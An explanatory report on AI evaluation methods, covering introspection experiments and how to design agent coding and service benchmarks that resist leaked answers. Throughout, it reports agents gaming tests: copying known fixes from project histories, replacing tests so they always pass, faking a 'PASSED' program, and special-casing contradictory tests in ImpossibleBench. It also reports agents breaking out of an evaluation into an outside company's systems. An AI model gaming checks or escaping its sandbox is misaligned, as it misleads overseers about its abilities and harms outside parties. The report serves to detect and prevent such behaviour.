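| Models with only basic training on text | No better than their false-alarm rate | Fairly frequent |

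Even the best models usually failed. Suppose researchers inject a thought in half of all trials, and Opus 4.1 correctly reports 20% of the injected thoughts with no false alarms. In a trial without a correct report, the probability that a thought was injected falls only from 50% to 0.40 / (0.40 + 0.50) = 44%. The 20% may be slightly too high, because Lindsey chose the layer and injection strength that worked best.

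A model could also pass the test if the injection made it say yes to everything. Lindsey injected the same patterns while asking unrelated questions whose answer was no, and found no increase in yes answers. Another version of the prompt let the model talk about a concept of its choice if it detected nothing, so it could mention the word without claiming detection. Opus 4.1 still succeeded in 18% of trials. But when the prompt asked only whether it was experiencing anything unusual, 2 of 50 responses suggested that it had noticed the injection.

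### Noticing a change without knowing what changed

In *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, Lederman and Mahowald (2026) repeated the experiment on two large open models, Qwen3-235B and Llama 3.1 405B, using 821 concepts instead of 50. They scored detecting an injection separately from naming the injected concept. Depending on the layer, Qwen detected between 3.6% and 53.9% of injections but named the right concept in at most 13.9% of trials. Neither model raised a false alarm in the 30 to 50 trials without an injection.

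When Qwen named the wrong concept, it guessed "apple" 74.8% of the time. Lederman and Mahowald conclude that the models can detect that something has happened but can't identify what, and that correct names come from the injection pushing the model to say the word. The wrong guesses support this less than they seem to, because anything loosely related to the injected concept was graded as correct, and the remaining guesses were bound to look unrelated.

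Other changes to the procedure provide better evidence. Lederman and Mahowald tried stopping the injection before Qwen began its response. Qwen still detected about as many injections, but it named the concept much less often when they had injected it in the middle or later layers. Wrong guesses also tended to appear about 12 words into the response and correct ones later, perhaps because the injection takes time to override the model's default guess.

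They also tested more demanding controls than Lindsey's unrelated questions. At one of the settings where detection worked best, injections led Qwen to claim in 29% of trials that it could feel its hands, and to agree in 16.3% that Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow. Qwen claimed to detect a thought more often than it made these absurd claims, but some of its claims of detection may still come from a tendency to agree with strange suggestions.

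In another control, Lederman and Mahowald injected a concept into Qwen but asked it whether *another* model had received one. At many layers, Qwen answered yes about as often as it did about itself, despite having no evidence about the other model. At the remaining layers it answered yes more often about itself, and in an earlier version of the paper they took this as evidence that Qwen had direct access to its own states. They lost confidence in that interpretation after finding that the prompt about the other model was much longer, and that an equally long prompt about Qwen itself also reduced detection.

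### Prompts that imitate an injection

Singh and colleagues questioned whether models detect injections or just anything unusual. In Lindsey's design, only the trials with an injection are unusual, so a model can succeed by reporting that something is odd. Singh and colleagues added a "gaslight" condition, in which they leave the activations unchanged but tell the model in the prompt that it is obsessed with a concept.

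Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen3-32B roughly reproduced Lindsey's results, with few false alarms and a fair number of detections. But when the only choices were an injection or no injection, they also frequently reported an injection in the gaslight trials. When they could also answer that the prompt had manipulated them, they still couldn't tell the two types of interference apart. Llama tended to answer that someone had altered its activations, and Qwen that nothing had happened.

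With only two options, a model that reports detecting a thought about the concept may instead just be following the gaslight prompt, which states that everything the model wants to say relates to that concept. The third option gives the model a correct way to describe what happened, so failure there is more informative. Even so, Qwen's preference for "nothing happened" looks more like a bias toward one answer than a general ability to detect oddness.

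Singh and colleagues also re-examined tests that sort sentences into two groups by the activations they produce in a model, then ask the model to label new sentences. A simple classifier did as well as the model, even though it saw only representations of the input words from before the network had processed them. A model can therefore infer a fact from the prompt even if no published text contains it.

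### What survives and who can run the tests

Despite these criticisms, the advantage in cross-prediction is still evidence that a fine-tuned model has information about its short responses that an outside model can't easily learn, but it doesn't show that the model observes its own states. A weaker form of Lindsey's central finding also holds, since altering the activations of some models makes them report that something is wrong, which they almost never do otherwise. For the open models, the evidence doesn't support the stronger claims that they can identify the injected concept or distinguish an injection from other oddities. Nobody has run these newer controls on Claude, so its detections could be more specific.

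None of the experiments establishes second-order computation. Singh and colleagues point out that a rule that prints "my activations were altered" whenever some internal number exceeds a threshold could be reliable without representing anything about itself. This is another case of the dispute over output and mechanism, but researchers can inspect a network's computations far more easily than a person's. They could check, for example, whether the network also uses that number to express less confidence in its answers.

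Inspecting a model requires access to its internals, which developers of the leading closed models don't normally give to outsiders. Singh and colleagues couldn't repeat Lindsey's experiment on the models he used, because those models' activations aren't available outside Anthropic. Developers can test their own models this way, but almost everyone else has to use open models and hope the results also apply to closed ones.

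Cross-prediction requires the ability to fine-tune both the target and a second model, but not access to activations. The second model should be about as capable as the target but behave differently, or there is no gap to measure. Binder and colleagues used 30,000 training examples per model. Comparing a model's answers about itself with its answers about AI in general requires far fewer resources, since the tester needs only ordinary access and a record of what the model did.

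Self-prediction has little practical use for short responses, as Binder and colleagues acknowledge, because the tester can run the prompt instead. It would be most useful for behaviour that takes too long to observe or is too dangerous to stage, but a tester would also find those predictions the hardest to check.

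## Building skill tests for agents in realistic software and service work

Tests of self-knowledge mostly use short prompts, so the tester controls nearly everything the model sees. An agent that repairs software or serves customers needs files, a command line, often the web, and somebody to talk to. Each of these makes the test more realistic but may also contain an answer the agent can copy.

### How tools and files give answers away

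An agent that can run code has many unintended ways to solve a task, as NIST's *Background* explains. The solution may be in the project's files, and it is often on the web. If the agent can run the tests that will grade it, it can adjust its output until they pass without fixing anything.

The clues can be hard to foresee. Cursor, which sells a coding tool, tested agents on an old bug in the program jq. Jain reports in *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains* that one agent tried to reproduce the bug with the copy of jq installed on the test machine. That copy was newer than the fix, so the bug didn't appear. The agent inferred that somebody had already solved the problem, which pushed it towards searching for the fix.

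Cursor also audited 731 runs by Claude Opus 4.8 on SWE-Bench Pro, which has longer tasks than its predecessor, SWE-bench Verified. The auditing model classified 63% of the successful runs as having retrieved the known fix instead of working it out. When Cursor removed the projects' histories and restricted network access, the score fell from 87.1% to 73.0%.

Retrieved fixes made up about 55 points of the original score (63% of 87.1), but sealing the tasks lowered the score by only 14 points. If the audit is roughly right, the agent could solve about three-quarters of those problems without the fix. A run in which an agent retrieves the answer is therefore no evidence that it has the skill, though it may still have it.

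The size of the effect depends on the set-up. Jain reports that sealing the tasks lowered the older Claude Opus 4.6's score on SWE-Bench Pro by less than one point. *Dissecting model behavior through agent trajectories* (2026) reports that deleting only the part of each project's history that came after the bug lowered the same model's score on the same benchmark from 57.45% to 50.58%. The harnesses differed, and Jain notes that the prompt affects how often agents look for a fix. An evaluator therefore can't measure the leak once and subtract the same amount from every model's score.

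### Choosing a bug and removing its fix

Suppose a designer wants to test whether an agent can find and fix the cause of a fault in unfamiliar code. The designer invents a task in which a hotel's booking program charges some guests for too few nights. The program records every arrival and departure as noon, divides the hours between them by 24, and rounds down. A two-night stay normally lasts 48 hours, but it lasts only 47 if the clocks go forward during the stay, so the program calculates 47 / 24 = 1.96 and charges for one night.

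The designer gets the program from a hotel company that has never published it. If the bug came from a public project, the agent could find the fix online. Planting a new bug in public code wouldn't help, because the agent could compare the broken file with the published original. Using a private program costs more and makes the task harder for outsiders to check.

To build a test from a bug that a company has already fixed, the designer starts from the last version that had it. Most projects use Git, a program that stores each saved change as a "commit", and the agent can read the fix in later commits if they are still there. One multilingual benchmark contained later commits in all but its Python projects. *Claw-SWE-Bench* (2026) tested eight models before and after removing them. No model's score rose, and Claude Opus 4.7's fell by 8.0 points.

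Earlier commits can also reveal the answer. *On the Reliability of LLM-Based Vulnerability Patching Benchmarks* (2026) describes a bug report that mentioned an old problem had come back. The agent found the earlier fix in the commit history and copied it almost line for line. The designer of the hotel task therefore replaces the whole history with a single commit.

She also looks for the fix outside the project's files, such as in an installed copy of the program or in its release notes. Zhu and colleagues mention that KernelBench, a test of writing code for graphics processors, even left correct answers in the processor's memory, where an agent's program could read them.

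### Writing and hiding the tests

The designer tells the agent that guests sometimes pay for the wrong number of nights when their stay includes a clock change, and that the charge should match the nights they stayed. The designer then works out how different repairs would affect the charges for three two-night stays.

| Repair | Stay in the bug report | Another spring stay | Autumn stay (49 hours) |
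|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 night | 1 night | 2 nights |
| Special case for the reported stay | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| Always round up | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| Round to the nearest whole number | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Count calendar dates | 2 | 2 | 2 |

A test of the reported stay alone would pass two wrong repairs. Testing all three stays rejects both and accepts either correct repair. The tests should check only what the program does. If the company's own fix added a function called `count_calendar_nights` and the tests call it by name, they will reject an agent that rounds correctly without defining that function.

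*SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026) requires instructions to state any new behaviour the hidden tests check, but not how the original fix achieves it. In one task, agents reported an application's name as "Sample.app", as the instruction implied, but the test expected "Sample". Engineers repaired the task by adding to the instruction that the ".app" suffix should be removed.

The tests should be off the agent's machine while the agent works. SWE-Lancer, a benchmark based on paid freelance programming, kept its tests in a password-protected archive that the agent could reach. Zhu and colleagues found that an agent without the password could still replace every test with one that always passes, and score 100% without completing any task.

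### Closing the network and grading a clean copy

Before the test, the designer installs the software libraries that the booking program needs, so the agent doesn't need the internet. NIST's AI centre, CAISI, follows the same policy for coding tests, according to NIST's *Practices for detecting and preventing evaluation cheating*. For cybersecurity tests, CAISI lets agents install packages and visit a list of approved sites, because they often have legitimate reasons to do so.

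Allowing only approved connections protects a test better than blocking known sources of answers. One of Cursor's agents found a mirror page that exposed a task's hidden tests and correct fix, and a designer can't block a page she doesn't know about. Dan and colleagues allow a connection only to the model, and turn off search tools that run outside the test machine. During an earlier round of their repairs, a leading model had copied fixes from GitHub on 351 tasks it solved. Once they blocked the site, it solved only 237 of those tasks.

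Isolation can also fail altogether. In July 2026, agents in an OpenAI evaluation broke into an outside company's systems, according to an August report by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models.

When the agent finishes, the grader should copy the agent's changes into a fresh installation and run the tests there. Dan and colleagues demonstrate the need for this with a script that edits no source code but replaces the Python program with one that prints "PASSED". A grader running on the same machine gives the script full marks. They also saw agents tamper with stored software libraries when they couldn't download a fix, and those changes don't show up in the list of changed source files.

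Grading on the same machine the agent used can also cause an honest agent to fail. In some runs, an agent temporarily set its changes aside and then restored them, which left behind compiled files from the unrepaired code. The grader loaded those files, so it tested the old program.

### Adding a second bug and a human solver

Even a well-sealed task may resemble something in the model's training text, so the designer adds a second task that needs the same skill but a different fix. The hotel's car park charges by the hour, and its program subtracts the entry clock time from the exit clock time. On the night the clocks go forward, it charges a driver who parks from 10 p.m. to 8 a.m. for ten hours, though only nine have passed. The booking program should ignore the missing hour, but the parking program should account for it, so copying the first fix leaves the second bug in place.

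The designer counts a success only if the agent repairs both bugs. Suppose skilled agents repair each bug 80% of the time, independently, while agents that can copy a fix for the first bug always repair that one but repair the second only 10% of the time. If the test included only the first bug, copiers would pass more often than skilled agents. When both repairs are required, skilled agents pass 64% of the time and copiers 10%, so a pass multiplies the odds that an agent is skilled rather than copying by 6.4.

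Another variant gives the agent a program that somebody has already repaired. *Coding Agents Don't Know When to Act* (2026) uses new, partly fixed and fully fixed problems, so an agent has to work out whether there is still anything to do. In the hotel task, an agent that sees what looks like the clock-change bug and applies the usual repair without checking could break a working program.

Finally, an engineer who hasn't seen the company's fix attempts both tasks with the same instructions and network restrictions. Dan and colleagues required this check for their edited instructions and kept an edit only if the second engineer's solution passed the hidden tests. If the engineer fails, the instructions may leave something out. One success shows that the task is possible but gives little idea of how hard it is.

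### What the SWE-bench audits found

OpenAI's two audits in 2026 show what happens when designers take these steps late or not at all. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) covers 138 of the benchmark's 500 tasks, chosen because OpenAI's o3 model didn't solve them consistently. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and they found serious flaws in 59.4%, or about 82 tasks. That is 16% of the whole benchmark, but the audit doesn't give the rate of such flaws among the tasks that o3 solved reliably.

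Most of the flaws made the tests too strict. In 35.5% of the audited tasks, the tests required a particular implementation. One test imported a function, `get_annotation`, whose name didn't appear in the instruction. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for features that weren't in the instruction. One task described a single fault in a mathematical function, but its tests came from a change that had fixed three.

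Tests that require a specific name the task doesn't give can favour copying over skill. An agent that works out a correct repair has little chance of guessing the name, while one that has memorised the original fix can reproduce it. A pass is then evidence that the model was trained on the answer. OpenAI noticed this when GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI's reviewers had considered almost impossible. One required a parameter called `edit_only`, and the model's reasoning included roughly which version of the software had introduced it.

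To check for contamination more widely, OpenAI had GPT-5 question three models about the tasks. All three could reproduce details of some original fixes, and Claude Opus 4.5 quoted a programmer's comment word for word. GPT-5 could see the fixes and might have leaked them in its questions, so another model checked the strongest cases for such leaks. This is good evidence that the models had seen some of the answers, but a model that can recite a fix when asked didn't necessarily use it in the test.

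OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro as a replacement, then withdrew the recommendation in July. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the benchmark's 731 public tasks are broken. An automated review judged 27.4% of the tasks to be broken, and engineers judged 34.1% to be broken. The engineers looked only at tasks that an automatic filter had flagged, so they could have missed other broken tasks.

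The best score on these tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. If the roughly 30% of tasks that were broken had all been impossible, no model could have scored above about 70%, so models must have passed a good number of them. Some of the broken tasks had tests so weak that incomplete repairs passed, and on others the models may have guessed the missing requirement or copied the fix. Artificial Analysis, a company that ranks models, had already dropped the benchmark after finding that some models copied fixes from the projects' histories, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*.

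In October, Dan and colleagues released a repaired version. Twenty-three engineers spent 404 hours on it, and the project repaired 391 tasks and discarded 89. Together, those tasks make up 66% of the original set, but that figure isn't comparable with OpenAI's 30%. For 228 of the repaired tasks, the main defect was in the grading or the machine's set-up, and many of those repairs only made the grader run fewer irrelevant tests.

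Claude Opus 5 solves 99.4% of the 642 remaining tasks, and the weakest of the 11 systems tested solves 87.2%. The leader fails only four tasks, so the full set can't measure much further progress at the top. Scores on a harder subset range from 52.9% to 98.0%, but it has only 51 tasks, so each task changes a system's score by about two percentage points.

The repairs could slightly favour Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6, because one of the audits looked for tasks that either model had failed despite a reasonable reading of the instruction. Nobody examined other models' failures in the same way. This bias can't explain most of the results, since that audit added only 39 of the 200 tasks flagged in the last round.

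A bigger limitation is that the fixes are still public, so a newer model may have read them in training. In February, OpenAI found much less of this in SWE-Bench Pro than in SWE-bench Verified, and no model could recite a complete fix. That finding is weak evidence about models trained since then.

### The Agentic Benchmark Checklist

Zhu and colleagues drew up their checklist after studying 17 widely used benchmarks and earlier reports of faults in them. It has three parts.

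- **Task validity** has ten checks on the tools, the environment and the implementation. For example, the designer should clear away anything left from earlier tasks, isolate the agent from the answers, and supply a program that solves the task to prove that it is possible.
- **Outcome validity** has different checks for different kinds of output. If the grader searches a reply for the right answer, for instance, an agent shouldn't be able to pass by listing every possible answer.
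- **Reporting** has 13 checks, which include publishing the data and code, comparing the results with suitable baselines, and estimating the effect of any flaw the designers couldn't remove.

They applied it to ten of the 17. Seven had problems with task validity, seven with outcome validity, and all ten with reporting. Eight came with no acknowledgment of weaknesses in their design. The table lists some of the errors and one from CVE-Bench, a cybersecurity benchmark that Zhu and colleagues repaired separately.

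| Benchmark | Flaw | Effect on scores |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-Lancer | The agent can replace the tests | Up to 100% with no task solved |
| τ-bench | The agent can list every possible answer | 40% too high |
| KernelBench | Tests vary the numbers but not the shape or layout of the data | About 31 points too high |
| WebArena | The grader ignores irrelevant extra text and accepts some empty replies | 1.4% to 5.2% too high |
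| OSWorld, browser tasks | Websites changed after the benchmark's release | 28 points too low for one agent |
| CVE-Bench | The grader looks for a command in a log without checking that it ran | 32.5% too high |

Zhu and colleagues report relative errors of up to 100%. An error that large could turn a true score of 20% into a reported 40%.

The checklist is better for finding faults than for grading benchmarks. It gives one point for each check passed, but a single failure made SWE-Lancer's scores meaningless, while some other failures hardly matter. The results also don't show how common faults are in general, because Zhu and colleagues chose well-known benchmarks and wrote the checks partly from faults that people had already found in them.

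### Simulated users who don't volunteer everything

In service work, the agent also needs information from a person. A language model usually plays this person and tends to be too helpful. *Disclosure-Gated User Simulation for Companion-Agent Evaluation* (Liu, He and colleagues, 2026) cites a study in which simulated users volunteered details, which raised agents' success rates above those of people. An agent could also score well just by asking many questions.

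Liu and colleagues test companion agents, which are meant to offer conversation and emotional support. Each simulated user has a list of things to disclose at three depths: facts, feelings and deep vulnerabilities. Five "gates", which open in order, determine how deep the user's disclosures may go.

1. The conversation has started.
2. The agent has asked a relevant open question, or the topic has come up naturally.
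3. The user feels heard, because the agent has accurately described a feeling without judging it or rushing to give advice.
4. The user feels safe, because the agent has kept this up for at least two exchanges.
5. The user trusts the agent deeply, because the agent has also responded well to a disclosed feeling, without avoiding it or lecturing.

Suppose a user says that work has been tiring. She is ashamed of a mistake she made there, and privately fears that she will lose her job, as her father lost his. An agent that keeps asking questions stays at the second gate and hears only facts. One that recognises her shame and stays with the subject may eventually hear about her father, though an open gate doesn't oblige her to talk about him. If the agent lectures her, she goes back one gate and becomes guarded. A bland reply returns her to the second gate from any higher one, so late in the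 conversation it closes more gates than a lecture does.

These rules controlled the artificial conversations that Liu and colleagues used to train the simulator, but they don't run during the test. The simulator is a language model that has learned to behave as if they did, so it may still disclose something too early.

When Liu and colleagues removed the information about each user's gates from the training data, the ranking of 12 companion agents changed more than it did when they repeated the test. The agents' individual scores showed no detectable change. Using an ordinary leading model to play the user raised every score but hardly changed the ranking. A designer therefore has to check both the scores and the ranking.

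The released simulator has a correlation of 0.993 with a published ranking. But that ranking came from an earlier benchmark with the same kind of gated user, so the correlation shows that the two simulators agree, not that real people would respond the same way. The gates also don't rule out imitation. They stop an agent that only asks questions, but one that has learned stock phrases for common feelings may be accurate often enough to open them. Giving the simulated users feelings that don't fit their situation, such as relief at losing a job, would make the stock phrases wrong.

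### Conflicting sources and hidden dependencies

Office work is often difficult because the information is spread over several places and doesn't agree. Suppose an email puts a meeting at 3 p.m., a later message moves it by an hour, and the calendar shows the organiser's time zone. An agent that copies the first time it finds will get the meeting time wrong. The task may also have a dependency that nobody mentioned, such as a reminder that has to move with the meeting.

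In *STAGE-Claw*, Liang, Yu and colleagues (2026) generate tasks like this automatically. An agent based on Claude Sonnet 4.6 writes the request, sets up real applications such as email, a calendar and notes, defines the correct final state, and writes a program to check it. The agent under test sees only the request and the applications. A second agent rebuilds the set-up twice to check that it comes out the same, and sends faulty tasks back for repair. People then review the tasks that pass. Each task costs $35 to $40 to build.

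The benchmark has 40 tasks. Claude Opus 4.7 got the highest average score of 11 models, at 77.1 out of 100, and MiniMax-M2.7 the lowest, at 47.5. The models attempted each task once, with reasoning switched off where possible, so the scores probably understate what they can do.

It isn't clear that conflicting sources caused the failures. Liang and colleagues found missing, incomplete or misdirected changes to the applications in 95.4% of the unsuccessful runs. An agent may write the wrong time because it believed the wrong email, or fail to write anything because it can't operate the calendar. Running each task again without the conflict would help distinguish these causes. If the agent still failed, the conflict wasn't the main problem.

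In *A Matter of TASTE*, Keren, Calderon and colleagues (2026) make customer-service tasks harder in a similar way. They add misleading records, such as a fully booked flight on the route the customer wants, and make the customer vaguer and less cooperative. To check that a task is solvable, they give another agent the correct actions in scrambled order with details missing. This is cheaper than asking a person, but an agent's success with these hints doesn't prove that the customer's instructions are enough without them.

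Gemini 3 Flash scored between 0.82 and 0.94 on the original tasks and between 0.28 and 0.61 on the new ones. The new tasks also require more varied combinations of actions, so the drop doesn't show how much of the original score came from shortcuts.

### Rules against copying in PaperBench and MLE-bench

Some tasks depend on published material. PaperBench, which OpenAI released in 2025, tests whether agents can reproduce the results of machine-learning papers. Agents may use the web, but a run that uses the papers' original code earns no credit. MLE-bench, from 2024, uses past contests from Kaggle, a site for data-science competitions. Its designers used a plagiarism detector to compare agents' code with solutions people had posted.

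Both rules are still reasonable, but neither is enough for current models. A list of forbidden pages doesn't cover copies hosted elsewhere, and a plagiarism detector can miss a borrowed method that the agent has rewritten. The papers and contests are also old enough that current models may have been trained on text about them. A high score on either benchmark now needs support from results on newer tasks.

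### What control costs in realism

An engineer who finds that somebody has already fixed a bug should normally use that fix. Working out the solution again wastes time and may introduce new mistakes. When the agent in the earlier example read that an old problem had returned and looked up the previous fix, it did what a good maintainer would do.

Sealing a task to prevent copying can also keep agents from looking up information they could legitimately use. In *Yet Even Less Is Even Better For Agentic, Reasoning, and Coding LLMs* (2026), agents can't open web pages, although some bug reports link to pages that explain the problem. If an agent's harness can't block the commands for reading a project's history, the evaluators count any run that used those commands as a failure, even if it solved the task. This rule prevents some copying, but it also penalizes an agent that read the history only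 to learn why a piece of code exists.

Overly broad rules do similar harm. NIST's evaluators used to forbid agents in one cybersecurity test from looking up any additional information about a vulnerability. They now allow agents to download and inspect the target program's source code, as human researchers do, but not to look up published attacks on it.

Whether to seal a task depends on what the score is for. The sealed score measures how well an agent repairs faults that nobody has solved, but the open score may matter more to someone who wants old, known bugs repaired quickly. Cursor measured 87.1% open and 73.0% sealed for the same model. Publishing both scores shows how much the agent relied on looking things up.

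Making instructions fair can also remove some of the skill a task is meant to test. Dan and colleagues repaired 119 tasks, mainly by stating requirements that the tests had enforced but the instructions had left out. An arbitrary name should be stated, because no amount of skill would reveal it. But part of a programmer's job is to notice what nobody has asked for. In the hotel task, a careful engineer would correct future charges without silently changing invoices that guests have already paid. An agent told to leave old invoices alone doesn't have to notice this for itself. But if the instruction leaves this out and a hidden test checks those invoices, the designer may be penalising an agent for a reasonable choice.

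One solution is to simulate a manager who knows the company's policy on old invoices and explains it only if the agent asks. The agent can then pass by leaving the invoices alone or by asking first. The manager must not reveal too much, a problem Liu and colleagues also have with their users.

The designer can also use the human solvers to decide which requirements to leave unstated. She gives several engineers the short instruction and checks whether they leave the old invoices alone. If nearly all of them do, she can fairly expect the same of an agent. If they disagree, she should state the requirement or stop testing for it.

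## Control runs and audits that show how a pass was earned

The most direct way to find out how often a system without the skill would pass a test is to run such a system on it. If it passes, the test accepts something other than the skill. Sealing the task and trying it on human solvers doesn't show how often this would happen.

### Baselines that lack the skill

The simplest baseline is an agent that does nothing. It catches tests that count an unchanged starting state as success, as τ-bench does on tasks where the agent should refuse a request. Zhu and colleagues found that such tasks made up 38% of the airline set and 6% of the retail set. An agent that returned empty responses therefore scored 38% on the airline tasks, while a GPT-4o agent scored 35%.

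The GPT-4o agent may still have solved some of the tasks that need action. Its share of those tasks could be anywhere from zero, if all its passes were on tasks where doing nothing works, to 35/62, or 56%, if none were. Reporting the two groups of tasks separately would show the actual share. Part of the problem remains, since *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026) reports that an empty run still passes 5 of τ-bench's 115 retail tasks.

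A grader can also miss work that an agent did. τ-bench computes a score only if the conversation ends in a recognised way, and *Silent Instrument Errors Reorder Agent Leaderboards* (2026) describes a general-purpose agent whose conversations often ended in other ways. Replaying the agent's actions through the grader raised its accuracy on 41 tasks from 30% to 43%. A script that performs the correct actions through the same harness could reveal this fault, but a do-nothing baseline can't.

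A guessing baseline shows how much of a score could come from chance. *CogArena* (2026) tests agents with psychology experiments on a screen. Its designers wrote a script that pressed random valid keys and ran it ten times on each of ten tasks. The script scored an average of 31.31, partly because it got full marks for reaching the end of every experiment. After an earlier run, the designers tightened two checks, dropped one and replaced another because random key presses had passed them too easily.

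An agent can also guess by giving every answer at once. According to Zhu and colleagues, an agent that printed the whole database would pass 2% of τ-bench's airline tasks and 3.6% of its retail tasks, because the grader only checks whether the right text appears somewhere in the reply.

Designers can build a baseline into the score itself. *Agent in a Bottle* (2026) does this with the formula

r = (s − b) / (a − b),

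where s is the model's score, b is the score of answers that contain no information about the item, and a is the score of the correct answers. On a multiple-choice test with four options, guessing gets 25%, so a model that gets 40% has r = 15/75 = 20%. The formula removes the credit for guessing, but the remaining 20% could still come from copying.

When the agent can see worked solutions, the designer should also run a program that returns the answer from the example most similar to the test item. If this program does well, the items are too close to the examples for a pass to require much skill. The Holistic Agent Leaderboard, which runs agents on public benchmarks, withdrew its results for a τ-bench agent that used worked examples. *Silent Instrument Errors Reorder Agent Leaderboards* reports that the leaderboard's analysts had found benchmark tasks among the examples. A nearest-example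 program would have found these exact matches before anybody ran the agent.

The remaining control removes an input that the agent is supposed to need. If a model answers questions about a document equally well without the document, the questions don't test reading. In *Artifact-to-Capability*, Ban, Yang and colleagues (2026) used this control on agents that learn from past games of Gomoku, in which players try to line up five stones. They gave a model the same 1,756 board positions with and without its notes from earlier games. The model found a good move in 8.0% of positions without the notes and in between 9.2% and 10.3% with them.

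But the notes mainly reduced illegal moves and didn't make the model better at choosing among legal ones. Without the notes, about half its moves were on occupied points. Suppose 16% of its legal moves are good. If half its moves are legal, it finds a good move 8% of the time, and if 60% are legal, it finds one 9.6% of the time without choosing any better. When Ban and colleagues counted only legal moves, the notes improved the results in none of 12 comparisons.

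In two runs without notes, the model chose different moves in 46.7% of positions. Its moves with notes differed from its moves without them in 59.8% to 78.2% of positions, so random variation accounted for much of the apparent effect. Any comparison of runs with and without an input needs a second run without the input to measure this variation.

### Planting an answer with AcquaBench

An agent can beat all these baselines and still get its answers by looking them up. *ProgramBench* (2026) tests whether models can rebuild programs from scratch. In one of its experiments, models had internet access but were told not to cheat. Nine language-model judges then voted on whether each run involved cheating. They flagged 20% to 36% of the three stronger models' tasks, mostly for looking up source code.

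Finding an answer during a run doesn't prove that the agent needed it, since it might have succeeded anyway. Luo and Peng (2026), in *Success Is Not Self-Explanatory*, introduced AcquaBench to test whether scores depend on answers acquired this way. They ran each question under three conditions:

1. **CLEAN:** the agent has only the information that the benchmark authorises.
2. **GOLD:** the researchers add a short claim containing the correct answer to one of the sources the agent can find.
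3. **SHAM:** the researchers add the same claim to the same source, but with a wrong answer of the same type and about the same length.

The questions came from HotpotQA, which requires combining facts from several Wikipedia passages. One question was who wrote the screenplay for Alain Resnais' second film. In CLEAN, the model gave three wrong names. In GOLD, it found a source naming Alain Robbe-Grillet and answered correctly. In SHAM, it gave the wrong name the researchers had planted.

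The table shows the share of correct answers. Each model answered 135 questions through four interfaces, for a total of 540 runs per condition.

| Model | CLEAN | GOLD | SHAM | GOLD − CLEAN | GOLD − SHAM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 53.0% | 70.9% | 45.0% | 18.0 points | 25.9 points |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 67.0% | 83.9% | 60.0% | 16.9 points | 23.9 points |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 72.0% | 83.3% | 64.3% | 11.3 points | 19.1 points |

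GOLD minus CLEAN measures how much the score rises when the correct answer becomes available. But having an extra claim to read could raise the score, whatever the claim said. GOLD minus SHAM controls for that, because the two conditions differ only in whether the planted answer is right. The gap of 19.1 to 25.9 points shows that the models scored higher because the planted answer was correct.

However, GOLD minus SHAM overstates how much an actual leak would raise the score, because the wrong answer in SHAM misled the models. They scored 7 to 8 points lower in SHAM than in CLEAN. To estimate inflation, an evaluator should use GOLD minus CLEAN, and use SHAM to check what caused the inflation.

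Luo and Peng also tested two of the models on 36 questions whose answers were split between two planted claims in different sources. For example, one source said that a film was dedicated to somebody identified only by a code, and another said that the code stood for Sam Phillips. GOLD still beat SHAM by 11.8 points for Llama 8B and 14.6 points for Qwen 32B.

Qwen 32B scored only 4.2 points higher in GOLD than in CLEAN, with a 95% interval from −4.9 to 13.2. Most of its 14.6-point gap between GOLD and SHAM therefore came from the wrong answers in SHAM. The evidence that a two-source leak raises scores is clearer for Llama, which gained 13.9 points over CLEAN.

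Luo and Peng also tried a detector that looks for a single source containing both the question's words and the model's answer. They tested it on pairs of successful runs, one with a planted answer and one without. When a single source held the planted answer, the detector ranked the run with that answer as more suspicious at least 92% of the time. When two sources held it, the detector did so only 38% of the time for Llama and 14% for Qwen. The researchers partly caused this failure by keeping only two-source questions on which the detector's scores would be low. The result shows that the detector can miss answers held in two sources, but not how many real leaks it would miss.

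A leak can also hide differences between models. Qwen 32B beat Qwen 14B by 5.0 points in CLEAN, but scored 0.6 points lower in GOLD. That 0.6-point difference was well within the margin of error, so the leak made it impossible to rank the two models from their GOLD scores.

These results come from a single dataset and from small models far behind current ones. Luo and Peng could build suitable claims for 135 of the 150 questions they drew, and those 135 tended to have shorter answers. The four interfaces searched the same collection, so they aren't four independent tests. The researchers planted every answer, so the results don't measure how often real benchmarks contain one. Whether finding one counts as a shortcut depends on which sources the task allows.

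### Tasks that nobody can pass honestly

A designer can also make a test impossible to pass honestly. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) changed the tests in existing coding benchmarks so that they contradicted the written instructions. For example, if the instructions ask for a function that recognises prime numbers, the altered test might require it to reject 7. The researchers told agents to follow the instructions and to stop and report any flawed test. An agent that passes has therefore broken the instructions, perhaps by editing the test or by writing code that treats 7 as a special case.

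They made two versions of each task. One changes a single expected result, and the other keeps the original test but adds a second that contradicts it. They discarded any SWE-bench task that either the original fix or an empty change passed, which left 349 tasks. The table gives the share of tasks that agents passed, where the paper's text or opening chart includes it.

| Model | One changed result | Contradictory tests |
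|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 76% | 54% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 70% | – |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 54% | 50% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 48% | – |
| o3 | 39% | 49% |

The pass rates depended heavily on the set-up. GPT-5 passed only 2.9% of the altered tasks from LiveCodeBench, a set of shorter programming problems. Changing the prompt from the loosest wording to the strictest reduced its pass rate on the contradictory version of those problems from 92% to 1%. Letting agents stop and ask for human help reduced GPT-5's rate on the contradictory SWE-bench tasks from 54% to 9%, but made much less difference to Claude Opus 4.1. Hiding the tests brought the rates close to zero, but agents also did worse on the original tasks.

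A pass proves that the agent's program contradicts the instructions, but not that the agent intended to cheat. On one task, Claude Opus 4.1 said its change kept the program compatible with older versions, and Zhong and colleagues couldn't tell whether this was an excuse or a misunderstanding. A failure is also ambiguous, because the agent may have refused the shortcut or not found one.

These rates also don't measure how many passes on ordinary tasks are unearned. An agent that changes a test when it can't pass honestly may still do honest work on tasks it can solve. Researchers have to examine ordinary passes to find out.

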